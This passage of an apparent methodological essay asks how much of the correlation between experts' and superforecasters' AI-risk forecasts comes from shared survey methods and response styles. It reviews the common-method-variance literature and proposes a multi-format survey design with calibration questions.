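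Karger and colleagues think the results fit people who look more for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. With less feedback, people's habits in using numbers could also have more influence, so the difference between short-range and long-range forecasts doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

A better comparison would use short-range events that are as improbable as the long-range ones. A few questions come close. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 1% probability, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This ninefold gap is about as large as the one on extinction caused by AI, which would be expected if the two groups use numbers differently, but also if the experts really expected faster progress. Superforecasters gave a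 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, which makes it harder to dismiss the experts' higher figures as a habit of giving higher numbers.

Accuracy scores provide more evidence. By the time of the 2025 follow-up, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and many of those 38 concerned unlikely events that did not happen. People who habitually give high probabilities should have scored worse on those questions and given higher estimates of existential risk, so accuracy would correlate negatively with estimates of risk. The institute found correlations close to zero. However, AI progressed faster than most participants expected, which improved the scores of people who gave higher probabilities to rapid progress, so the two effects could have cancelled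 out. A test limited to non-AI questions about unlikely events that did not happen would be more informative.

### Settled figures and shared pessimism

Many of the experts had thought about existential risk for years, and some came with figures from the literature. Karger recalls arguments in which an expert cited Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and a superforecaster replied that Ord's figures were just one philosopher's opinion. People who repeat a published figure aren't turning a feeling into a number, so their own habits with numbers have little effect on the answer. But borrowed figures can also create correlation, because anyone who copies a book's estimates copies them as a set.

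Copying Ord can't easily explain the correlation between forecasts about AI and nuclear war. Ord put the existential risk over the century from 2021 at about 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pathogens, but only 0.1% from nuclear war. A forecaster who copied him would give high figures for AI and biological risks, but a nuclear figure close to the superforecasters' median of 0.074% and well below the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

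Discussion could also have reduced differences in how participants used numbers. A participant who used 5% for "very unlikely" would have met teammates who used 0.01% for it. If such differences were the main source of disagreement, participants should have been able to discover and correct them fairly easily. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI went from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI experts, so the ratio between the groups fell only from 12 to about 8. This suggests most of the gap was real disagreement, though people can also become attached to a number once they have defended it in writing.

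A forecaster's general outlook is a serious alternative to number use as an explanation for the correlation, because it would produce the same pattern across AI, nuclear and biological risks. Karger says the correlation may reflect an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Rodriguez asked whether it might come from some people being too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Karger answered that this was possible and that the data could not distinguish it from a belief that the risks are connected.

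The participants may see such connections. Karger mentions the view that advances in AI will increase biological and nuclear risks. A person who holds this view and expects rapid advances has reason to raise all three estimates. In the project with 22 participants, a war of at least a year between major powers by 2030 was one of the events that would most change the concerned group's forecasts. Karger suggests that the group expects such a war to accelerate investment in AI. The group's answers are evidence of belief-to-belief inference, because its members said how a change in one belief would alter another.

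Community membership could have a similar effect. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members work on existential risk. Members read the same authors and hear the same arguments about several risks. They may also pick up the same way of using numbers, such as treating 10% as an ordinary answer for a risk that others would call tiny. Comparing correlations among people who had and had not attended a meetup would show whether the community accounts for much of the overall pattern, but not whether its members share beliefs or just use numbers in the same way.

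Another commenter suspected that personality influenced the forecasts. Experts are less likely than superforecasters to choose to spend months on a forecasting tournament, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter proposed giving participants a personality test and expected the people most worried about AI to score higher on openness and neuroticism. If neuroticism correlated with all the risk estimates, that would support the idea that a shared disposition influenced them, since differences in how people use numbers offer no clear reason for such a correlation.

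The tournament also contains small-probability questions with known answers, because participants predicted what the superforecasters and experts would forecast, and the institute has those forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They might do this because they favour large numbers or because they assume that others share their views. The predictions about nuclear war could help to distinguish these explanations. If a tendency to give large numbers is responsible, then among participants whose own nuclear forecasts are similar, those who overestimate others' answers on AI should also overestimate their answers on nuclear war. If participants are only projecting their views on AI, their errors about nuclear war should be unrelated to their errors about AI.

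## How much correlation a shared method usually adds

Most of the surveys discussed so far asked about each belief in only one way, so they can't show directly how much of a correlation comes from the method. Psychologists and management researchers have used more than one method to measure other things, such as personality and job satisfaction, but they disagree about what the results mean. Podsakoff and colleagues, in their 2023 review, consider method bias common and hard to remove. Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?*, doubts that a shared method by itself inflates correlations much. Lance et al. hold that it does inflate them, but that noise offsets nearly all of the effect.

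### Estimates of the method share

Most estimates come from multitrait-multimethod matrices. For example, employees and their supervisors might each rate the employee's diligence and friendliness. Their agreement about diligence is evidence of a real trait. If a supervisor's ratings of diligence and friendliness correlate more strongly than ratings of the two traits by different people, researchers attribute the extra correlation to the shared method. A factor analysis then divides the variance of each measure into trait, method and noise.

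Podsakoff and colleagues list seven analyses of published data that estimated how much of the variance method accounts for. The estimates range from 18% to 32% and average 24%. The largest analysis, by Cote and Buckley (1987), covered 70 matrices from psychology, sociology, marketing, education and business, and found 26%. Doty and Glick (1998) got the highest figure, 32%, from 28 matrices in the social sciences. Lance et al. got the lowest, 18%, from 18 matrices.

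The share of variance due to method depends heavily on the subject. In Cote and Buckley's data, as Podsakoff and colleagues reported in 2003, it was 23% for measures of job performance and 41% for attitudes. In a study of 164 manufacturing plants, three employees at each plant rated its market performance. Method accounted for 4% of the variance in ratings of price but 25% in ratings of product quality, presumably because price leaves less room for judgment. Answers about AI risk are more like attitudes and quality ratings than price ratings, so their method share could well be above average.

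The estimates also depend on what counts as a method. In the panel discussion *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), Lance argues that raters often have different but equally valid views of an employee. An analysis that treats raters as methods would count this real difference as method variance. A Chinese review by Zhu et al., *共同方法变异是“致命瘟疫”吗？* ("Is common method variance a 'deadly plague'?"), reports that some later estimates are lower, at 6.59% to 16%.

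Another much-cited figure comes from *Response styles in marketing research* (Baumgartner and Steenkamp, 2001), which studied five response styles in representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. Some pairs of the 14 consumer attitudes and traits it examined correlated more strongly than others, and response styles explained 27% of the variance in the size of those correlations. This does not mean that styles make up 27% of an answer or add 0.27 to a correlation.

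### When inflation and noise cancel

If two questions share one method completely and have the same variance shares, the measurement model reduces to:

observed r = trait share × true r + method share

| Estimate | Trait share | Method share | Observed r if true r is 0 | Observed r if true r is 0.5 | True r at which the effects cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lance et al. | 40% | 18% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
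| Average of the seven analyses | 41% | 24% | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Cote and Buckley, all measures | 42% | 26% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Cote and Buckley, attitudes | 30% | 41% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The correlations in the last row are higher than those Podsakoff and colleagues calculated, which were 0.23 for unrelated attitudes and 0.52 for perfectly related ones. They assumed that the two attitudes were measured with different methods that correlate at 0.56. If both attitude questions use the same method, the same shares of variance give correlations of 0.41 and about 0.70.

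In a 1993 study of life satisfaction, Lance and a co-author found that the effects of shared method and noise almost exactly cancelled. The average correlation was 0.30 as observed and 0.29 after correcting for both. In the panel discussion, Lance says this may have been a coincidence and that nobody knows how widespread such cancellation is. Judging by the table, it seems to depend on the size of the true correlation. With the shares from Lance et al., the two effects cancel when the true correlation is 0.30, close to the corrected value of 0.29 in the life satisfaction study.

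Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2021), in *The biasing effect of common method variance*, show algebraically that inflation is larger when the true correlation is low. Cancellation therefore gives some reassurance to a researcher who already knows that two beliefs are moderately related, but it doesn't help one who is asking whether two beliefs about AI are related at all.

### The case against automatic inflation

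Studies based entirely on self-reports contain many correlations near zero. Spector's main argument is that this would not happen if answering the same questionnaire were enough to make answers correlate. In *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* (1987), Spector also examined multitrait-multimethod data, links with acquiescence and social desirability, and records of absenteeism, and found little evidence of bias in well-developed measures.

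Spector accepts that answers are biased, but thinks the biases belong to particular combinations of question and method, and would drop the term "method variance". This fits several AI cases. For instance, a preference for large percentages affects estimates of the probability of extinction but not estimates of the number of years until a milestone.

A near-zero observed correlation does not rule out a large method effect, because the effect could be offsetting a negative true correlation. With the shares from Lance et al., a true correlation of −0.45 would be observed as zero. But it is unlikely that every near-zero correlation results from a negative true correlation of just the right size. In the survey by Choukhmane and Earnest, expected stock returns were almost unrelated both to expected job security and to the chance of living to 75, and there is no obvious reason why either true correlation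 should be strongly negative. Many such results would count against a large method effect that is the same for every question.

Bozionelos and Simmering (2022) defend a similar position in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*. They distinguish method variance from method bias, which they define as method variance large enough to lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. In their review of 1,710 studies from six journals that publish human resource management research, statistical tests rarely detected such bias. They also cite a simulation in which a shared method inflated correlations between typical scales only when it accounted for more than 60% of the variance.

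Podsakoff and colleagues reply that these conclusions depend on weak tests. The most popular, Harman's single-factor test, indicates a problem only if the first factor explains more than half of the variance. In the imagined survey of nine unrelated AI beliefs, the first component explained 25%, so the survey would pass easily. With nine questions, the first component would reach 50% only if the method created correlations of about 0.44 between every pair. The simulation is also hard to reconcile with the measurement model when the true correlation is zero, because even a method share of 20% then produces an observed correlation of 0.20.

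### Comparisons that change the method

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by comparing a correlation across different ways of collecting the answers. Podsakoff and colleagues examined 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). On average, correlations were 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when one person had rated both variables, depending on whether the variables were positive, like job satisfaction, or negative, like burnout.

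Not all of that difference is bias, because a colleague may know little about the person being rated. The comparison is hardly possible for forecasts, since nobody else can report how likely a forecaster thinks a catastrophe is.

A delay between questions is easier to apply to forecasts. In 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses, those between two negative variables were 1.44 times as large when both were measured in a single session as when they were measured at different times. The ratio was about 1.2 for two of the other three combinations of positive and negative variables, and slightly below 1 for the last. If the 1.44 ratio held for two AI risks, a delay would reduce a correlation of 0.6 to 0.42 and one of 0.2 to 0.14. But people can change their minds during a delay, which also weakens correlations, and a delay wouldn't remove the effect of lasting response styles.

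The distance between questions on the page can matter even more. Podsakoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which Weijters and others placed pairs of statements either next to each other or at least six statements apart.

| Pair of statements | Six or more apart | Next to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Related, worded in the same direction | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Related, worded in opposite directions | −0.26 | −0.06 |

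The values for unrelated statements are the most direct estimate here of what response habits add on their own. They are far below 0.24 and close to the 0.03 to 0.05 suggested for acquiescence in Field's survey. Putting related statements side by side raised their correlation by 0.27, perhaps because people remember their last answer and try to be consistent. This result may apply more to questions about AI risks than the one for unrelated statements does, because those questions resemble one another and often follow one another. It isn't clear whether related statements give a truer correlation when they are side by side or further apart, since seeing them together may also make people think more carefully about how they are connected.

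Surrounding questions can have a similar effect. In another experiment in the same review, people rated how favourable and how fair an outcome was. The two ratings correlated at 0.10 when the questions were placed among positive items and at 0.50 when they were placed among negative ones. A questionnaire about AI dangers also places each question among negative ones.

### How long response styles last

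A response style can link answers given at different times only if it persists. Acquiescence and extreme responding are largely but not completely consistent within one questionnaire, according to *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires*.

Over longer periods, researchers have to avoid mistaking a stable opinion for a stable style. In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert therefore gave the same people two questionnaires a year apart, each with a different random selection of questions. Four styles still had an important stable component. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2015) used random sets of questions from a German panel study and found that lasting differences between people explained 49% to 59% of the variance in extreme responding and acquiescence.

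Response styles can therefore still add about half as much to the correlation between two answers given eight years apart as they do within a single session. If they add 0.10 in one session, they would add about 0.05 after eight years. Asking the second question later removes the effect of a passing mood more reliably than the effect of a response style.

### From the public to AI researchers

Most of these figures come from employees, consumers and the general public. Podsakoff and colleagues expect more bias when respondents lack education or have thought little about the topic. AI researchers are well educated, but many have thought little about human extinction. The surveys that compared opposite wordings also don't clearly show whether education reduces acquiescence.

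Mental load may matter as well as schooling. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, cite experiments in which people acquiesced more when they had to keep something else in mind. An expert who answers dozens of unfamiliar probability questions in one sitting may be under a similar load.

Knowledge of the topic can also make answers more extreme. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) reports that people who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, but not to questions about performance, and suggests that this was because they were more confident. If so, their extreme answers express what they believe, and a researcher who removed those answers as a response style would also remove the effect of their knowledge.

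Even if AI researchers had exactly the same habits as the public, their method share would be smaller if they disagreed more about AI.

### Response styles as personality

According to Peterson, Rhi-Perez and Albaum in *A cross-national comparison of extreme response style measures*, researchers first treated response styles as measurement error, then spent many years studying them as signs of personality. The German panel study also raises the possibility that response styles reflect personality, since a habit that lasts eight years looks much like a trait. In the panel discussion, Conway makes a related objection about negative affectivity, which researchers on work stress have treated as a source of method bias. It may be a real part of what they study, in which case controlling for it removes valid variance.

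Suppose two AI risk answers correlate at 0.40 with each other, and each correlates at 0.40 with a score for giving high answers. Controlling for the score gives:

(0.40 − 0.40 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.29

The better figure is 0.29 if the score reflects only a habit of answering. But if it reflects a pessimism that makes people expect both disasters, the control has removed some of the correlation that comes from that pessimism. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it does not show which explanation is right. Spector likewise warns that when a correlation shrinks after such a control, this does not show that the controlled variable caused it.

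Henninger and Plieninger describe the links between response styles and personality as inconsistent. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* found more acquiescence and extreme responding in Mediterranean countries than in northwestern Europe. It also found that ratings diverged from national consumer statistics and from what people said they did. These findings suggest the ratings reflected something besides attitudes, though differences between countries may not have the same causes as differences between individuals. Even if a style is a lasting trait, it may be unrelated to a person's view of AI.

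### A correlation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6

A correlation of 0.2 between two AI risk answers could come entirely from the shared method if the method share were 20%, which is below the average of the seven analyses. With the shares from Lance et al., the true correlation would be 0.05, and with the shares for attitudes it would be −0.69. But if response habits add only 0.04 to 0.09, as they did for unrelated statements, more than half of the 0.2 remains unexplained. A correlation of this size is therefore equally weak evidence for or against a connection between the beliefs.

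Unrelated beliefs would need a method share of 60% to produce a correlation of 0.6. The highest estimate that Bozionelos and Simmering found in any quantitative review was 54%, and they advise against relying on it. Some real connection is therefore likely, whether a shared disposition or an inference from one belief to the other. Its strength is much less certain. The true correlation would be 0.65 with the shares for attitudes, 0.88 with the average shares, and above 1 with those from Lance et al. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the last case would require the two questions to contain less noise or share more method than the measures in that review. If the questions were next to each other, the experiment on distance suggests that separating them might have brought the correlation closer to 0.35.

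These estimates come mostly from ratings of jobs, people and products, often averaged over several questions. AI surveys often use a single probability for each risk, and when most answers are small, a few high ones can greatly increase the correlation. In the earlier example, one tenth of respondents answered 50% to every question, which produced a correlation of 0.89 between unrelated risks. A correlation of 0.6 between two extinction forecasts in raw percentages is therefore weaker evidence of a real connection than the same correlation between two ratings, unless the rank correlation is also high.

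## A survey design that would separate method from belief

An AI survey could measure how much of a correlation comes from question format by asking the same people about several beliefs in several formats. The Forecasting Research Institute came close when it asked college graduates for percentages and then for "1 in X" answers, but it added a list of example risks at the same time. Format can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *Proposal for one 3-group SB-MTMM experiment in ESS Round 9* (DeCastellarnau, Revilla and Weber, 2023) cites a case in which the same people answered the same questions twice, and changing only the number of response categories turned a significant negative correlation into a significant positive one.

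### Three beliefs in several formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In an AI survey, the traits could be three beliefs:

- the chance that advanced AI will exist by 2040
- the chance that its developers will fail at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals they intend
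- the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100

Respondents would give each probability as a percentage, as "1 in X", and by choosing between paired statements. For example, they might choose whether extinction caused by AI is more or less likely than rolling two sixes in a row. Repeating the choice with rarer and rarer events gives a graded score without requiring anyone to write a number.

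The table contains invented rank correlations for percentages and paired choices. The bold figures compare answers about the same belief in different formats.

| | Arrival, % | Alignment, % | Extinction, % | Arrival, choice | Alignment, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, % | 0.39 | | | | |
| Extinction, % | 0.43 | 0.53 | | | |
| Arrival, choice | **0.62** | 0.21 | 0.27 | | |
| Alignment, choice | 0.22 | **0.54** | 0.36 | 0.38 | |
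| Extinction, choice | 0.26 | 0.36 | **0.58** | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Different beliefs correlate at 0.45 on average when measured in the same format and at 0.28 when measured in different formats, so the difference of 0.17 is due to format. Campbell and Fiske interpret their invented example the same way, attributing the difference between 0.51 and 0.22 to method.

They also set four requirements. First, answers about the same belief in different formats should correlate substantially. Second, that correlation should be higher than those between different beliefs in different formats. Third, it should be higher than those between different beliefs in the same format. Fourth, the pattern of correlations among the beliefs should be similar in every part of the table. The invented data meet all four, though alignment only just passes the third, at 0.54 against 0.53. Throughout the table, alignment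 and extinction correlate most strongly, and arrival and alignment most weakly.

The bold figures also make it possible to estimate how much of each answer's variance comes from belief, which a single-format survey cannot do. In the measurement model, this share is the average of the bold figures, 0.58, if the two formats share no method effect. Format accounts for 0.17 and noise for the remaining 0.25. The true correlation between two beliefs is then 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48. The within-format figure of 0.45 was close to this only because noise happened to offset the format effect.

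### When noise looks like a format effect

Campbell and Fiske's comparison depends on the formats being about equally noisy. Suppose different beliefs correlate at 0.45 when both are measured as percentages but only 0.17 when both are measured as paired choices, because the choices are much noisier. With no format effect, the correlation across formats would be the square root of 0.45 × 0.17, or 0.28. A researcher who compared this only with the 0.45 would mistake the difference of 0.17 for a format effect.

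One of Campbell and Fiske's real examples shows why the comparison is still worth making. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, but the correlations were 0.19 and 0.08 when one attitude came from the interview and the other from a checklist of descriptive traits. Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was no evidence of the general attitude towards authority that the 0.64 alone might suggest.

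The checklist was noisy, and the two attitudes correlated at only 0.23 within it. But noise alone would give a correlation of about 0.38 across the two methods, the square root of 0.64 × 0.23, so a method effect seems likely even in such a small sample. A survey that finds a general worry about AI from percentages alone has the same limitation the interviews would have had without the checklist, because it has no second method for comparison.

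### Habits that follow a person across formats

The correlation of 0.28 that remains across formats may still partly reflect response styles. Someone who writes 10% for "very unlikely" may also write "1 in 10", so switching formats would not reveal the habit. Campbell and Fiske acknowledge this problem, noting that the independence of two methods is a matter of degree.

If a habit adds the same amount to every correlation across formats, including those for the same belief, it has to come out of both the 0.28 and the 0.58:

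| Correlation added by a habit shared across formats | True correlation between beliefs |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.28 | 0.00 |

Suppose percentages about one belief correlate at 0.36 with "1 in X" answers about another, but answers in either format correlate at only 0.28 with paired choices, the third format. Percentages and "1 in X" answers both require people to write a number, so how people use numbers is a likely source of the extra 0.08. A tendency to choose "more likely" in every pair could still inflate the 0.28.

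Waiting between questions may remove some response habits better than others. Cernat and Oberski (2023), in *Estimating Measurement Error in Longitudinal Data Using the Longitudinal MultiTrait MultiError Approach*, followed members of a British panel over three waves. They found that the tendency to give socially desirable answers was very stable, but the effects of the response scale were not. If AI researchers feel that colleagues expect them to take extinction seriously, or to dismiss it, that pressure could affect their answers in every format and session.

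### Randomised formats and balanced direction

In AI Impacts' surveys, each person answers all the timing questions in the same format, which adds correlation to the pooled data. Randomising the format separately for each question avoids this, because the format of one question then doesn't predict the format of the next.

Randomisation reduces the format effect but doesn't remove it, because some pairs of answers will still share a format by chance. With three formats, this happens a third of the time, so the average correlation in the invented survey would be 0.45 / 3 + 0.28 × 2 / 3 = 0.34, provided that the researcher first puts the answers from each format on a common scale. Reporting the two kinds of pairs separately recovers the correlations of 0.45 for same-format pairs and 0.28 for different-format pairs.

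Balanced direction controls for a preference for high numbers. Half of the questions, chosen at random for each person, would ask for the chance that the event does *not* happen, and the researcher would subtract those answers from 100%. Suppose answers in different formats then correlate at 0.28 when both questions have the same direction and at 0.18 when they have opposite directions. By the method used for acquiescence, the preference for high numbers contributes 0.05 to the same-direction correlation, and everything else contributes 0.23.

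Respondents can miss a negation, as they do with reversed statements. Reversal also makes small risks harder to express, since a person who would write 0.1% has to write 99.9% instead and may round it to 100%. A warning at the start might help. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a study in which telling respondents to expect negatively worded items reduced careless answers but didn't eliminate them.

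### Answer options that fit the question

Agree-disagree options add a step, because respondents have to form an opinion and then work out how far it agrees with the survey's statement. A survey can instead offer the possible opinions themselves, for example from "very easy" to "very difficult" on a question about how difficult alignment is.

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested both kinds of question in the European Social Survey. In one experiment, people in 14 countries were asked how often doctors treat patients as equals and how often doctors discuss a treatment before deciding on it. Respondents answered once on a scale from "never" to "always" and once by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The table gives the average share of variance in the answers that came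 from the belief.

| Answer options | Treat patients as equals | Discuss treatment first |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" to "always" | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agree or disagree that doctors "usually" do this | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Agree or disagree that doctors "rarely" do this | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Their averages imply that method effects accounted for roughly 20% to 30% of the variance in the agree-disagree answers and none of the variance in the others. Both questions used the same frequency scale, so a shared scale was apparently not enough to create a method effect.

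The advantage reversed on a third question, about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The frequency scale scored only 0.21, while the "usually" version scored 0.48. Saris and colleagues suggest that patients don't know what doctors keep from them. Many respondents to an AI survey may know just as little about the difficulty of alignment, so better answer options might help less there than they did with the first two questions.

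### Markers and events of known frequency

The survey needs at least one marker question in each format, since an agree-disagree marker would not show how people use "1 in X". The marker questions should be about topics more neutral than the chance of a sunny day.

Events of known frequency are more informative, because the researcher can compare each answer with the truth. After answering the AI questions, respondents could estimate the chance of dying from lightning, for example. This order would keep the estimate from influencing their forecasts. An answer of 1 in 3,000, when the true chance is 1 in 300,000, is too high by a factor of 100.

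An error on one event, such as death by lightning, shows little about how a person uses numbers, since the person may just know nothing about lightning. Suppose people's habits in using numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and their errors of knowledge have a standard deviation of 1. The error on one event then correlates at 0.45 with the habit, but the average error over ten unrelated events correlates at 0.85. The ten events should include neutral or pleasant ones, such as a random newborn becoming US president, because a pessimist might overestimate every kind of death.

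The average error is also a better reference than a single risk. In the earlier example of unrelated beliefs about AI and nuclear war, dividing by one reference risk raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.50. Subtracting each person's average log error on the ten events would instead lower it to 0.09.

These questions could also settle a disagreement about what an answer of 5% means. AI Impacts doubts that people write 5% when they mean something tiny. It argues that a person whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that answers such as 10% or 50% are even harder to explain this way. If many people who write 5% for extinction also write 5% for lightning, this argument is wrong. If they instead write a tiny figure for lightning, they can use small numbers and chose not to for AI.

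Accurate estimates about lightning don't guarantee accurate forecasts about extinction. By comparing a person's estimates with known frequencies, we can check only whether they are sensible for events that have been counted. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### Giving each person part of the survey

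Asking everybody about every belief three times would be tiring, and people would remember their earlier answers. A split-ballot design assigns respondents at random to groups that receive different versions of the questions. DeCastellarnau and colleagues describe a design with three groups, in which each person answers in only two formats. For the AI survey, it would look like this:

| Group | First set of answers | Second set of answers |
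|---|---|---|
| 1 | Percentages | "1 in X" |
| 2 | "1 in X" | Paired choices |
| 3 | Paired choices | Percentages |

Each pair of formats occurs in one group, and each format comes first for a third of the sample. The European Social Survey repeats the questions at the end of the interview and asks respondents to treat them as completely new.

The two sets of questions should be at least far enough apart for people to forget their first answers. Saris and colleagues cite evidence that this takes at least 20 minutes, and their own experiments left about an hour. AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes, so an AI survey would probably need a second session. Forgetting may not be enough, since Podsakoff and colleagues report that delays of three weeks to a month noticeably weakened correlations but a one-hour delay did not.

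A distracting task between the two sets might be a substitute. Rubenstein, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the efficacy of psychological separation to address common method variance*. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, a 7.5-minute task lowered 20 of 39 correlations by as much as a two-week delay or a change of rater did. A 5-minute task did so for none of the correlations, and a 10-minute task for 12. The longest task oddly worked less well than the middle one, so the results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

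Split-ballot data are also hard to analyse. *The split-ballot multitrait-multimethod approach* (2011) reports that the statistical models often fail to reach a solution or produce impossible values, and that three groups work better than two. DeCastellarnau and colleagues advise against using formats that are too similar, as percentages and "1 in X" could be.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) notes that the most complete model of traits and methods often fails even on simulated data built to fit it. Marsh, Guo and colleagues return to Campbell and Fiske's simpler comparisons, but use several questions for each combination of trait and method so that they can correct for noise and test each comparison formally. To do the same, the AI survey would ask about each belief in two or three ways within every format.

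Separating more sources of error requires more groups. SOEP's *Separating Systematic Measurement Error Components Using MTMM in Longitudinal Studies* describes a German panel experiment on attitudes to immigration that used 56 random groups to separate the effects of the scale, social desirability, acquiescence and noise. Dividing Field's 111 respondents into that many groups would put only about two people in each.

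### How many people the comparison needs

Correlations from small samples are too imprecise for this kind of comparison. For two small correlations in separate groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total. At AI Impacts' 2023 response rate of 15%, that would require about 21,000 invitations, slightly more than AI Impacts sent. The same formula gives the smallest difference that existing samples could reliably detect if researchers split them in half:

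| Survey | People | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 | 0.55 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 | 0.44 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 0.21 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 0.11 |

Larger correlations are easier to tell apart. The difference between 0.45 and 0.28 would require about 410 people per group.

Asking the same people in both formats reduces the number of respondents needed far more. A researcher could compare the correlation between two percentages with the correlation between one of those percentages and a paired choice about the other belief. Chance differences between samples affect both correlations in much the same way and partly cancel. If answers about the same belief correlate at 0.58 across formats, detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two correlations takes about 660 people. In the three-group design, each pair of formats occurs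 in only one group, so testing every pair would take about 2,000 people.

### Why corrections after the survey are weaker

Researchers who have already collected answers in one format often turn to statistical corrections. The result of Harman's single-factor test, which uses a threshold of half the variance, depends on the length of the questionnaire. If all answers correlate at 0.45 regardless of length, the first component explains 63% of the variance with three questions, 51% with nine and 48% with twenty, so only the longest survey passes. In a review of 1,619 sources, Howard et al. found that the first factor explained no more variance in studies with one method than in studies with several.

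The marker-variable correction estimates the method effect from the correlation between a marker and one of the survey's answers, then removes it from the other correlations. With a marker correlation of 0.10, a correlation of 0.45 becomes (0.45 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.39. The correction assumes that method affects every answer equally and can only raise correlations. Podsakoff and colleagues add that researchers often choose, after the fact, a marker that doesn't resemble the other questions. Even a good marker has nothing to do with AI, so it cannot capture a respondent's effort to keep two AI forecasts consistent.

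A third approach adds an unmeasured method factor to the statistical model and lets it influence every answer. In an AI survey where every question concerns a danger, general pessimism would also influence every answer, and the model could not separate the two. Podsakoff and colleagues cite simulations in which this technique correctly identified the presence or absence of method variance only about 41% of the time. In another simulation, modelling one method factor when there were several sometimes gave worse results than modelling none.

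They are more positive about measuring a specific source of bias directly and including that measure in the model. The average error on events of known frequency would be such a measure, but researchers have to plan for it before sending out the survey.

### The costs of a better design

The full design takes more of respondents' time. Each person would answer questions about three beliefs twice, estimate ten known frequencies and answer several marker questions, probably over two sessions. Some would not return for the second. If those who did were unusually interested in AI risk, the survey would have removed a method effect but made the sample less representative.

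Mixed formats can also confuse people, which is why AI Impacts keeps one timing frame per person. A respondent who has just written "20" to mean 20% may write "20" again when a question asks for odds in the form "1 in N", where it would mean 5%. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and this could also show whether they notice a change of format.

Confusion lowers correlations by adding noise to the answers. Suppose changing formats reduces the share of variance due to belief from 0.58 to 0.40. Different beliefs would then correlate across formats at 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.19 instead of 0.28. A researcher might conclude that the design had removed more bias, when respondents had only made more mistakes. The researcher could detect this by checking the correlation between answers about the same belief, which would also fall, from 0.58 to 0.40.

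Without that check, a lower correlation is ambiguous. In one study that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, a measure of people's self-regard explained 31% less of the variance in job satisfaction when the researchers added unrelated questions and changed the response formats. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one caused the drop.
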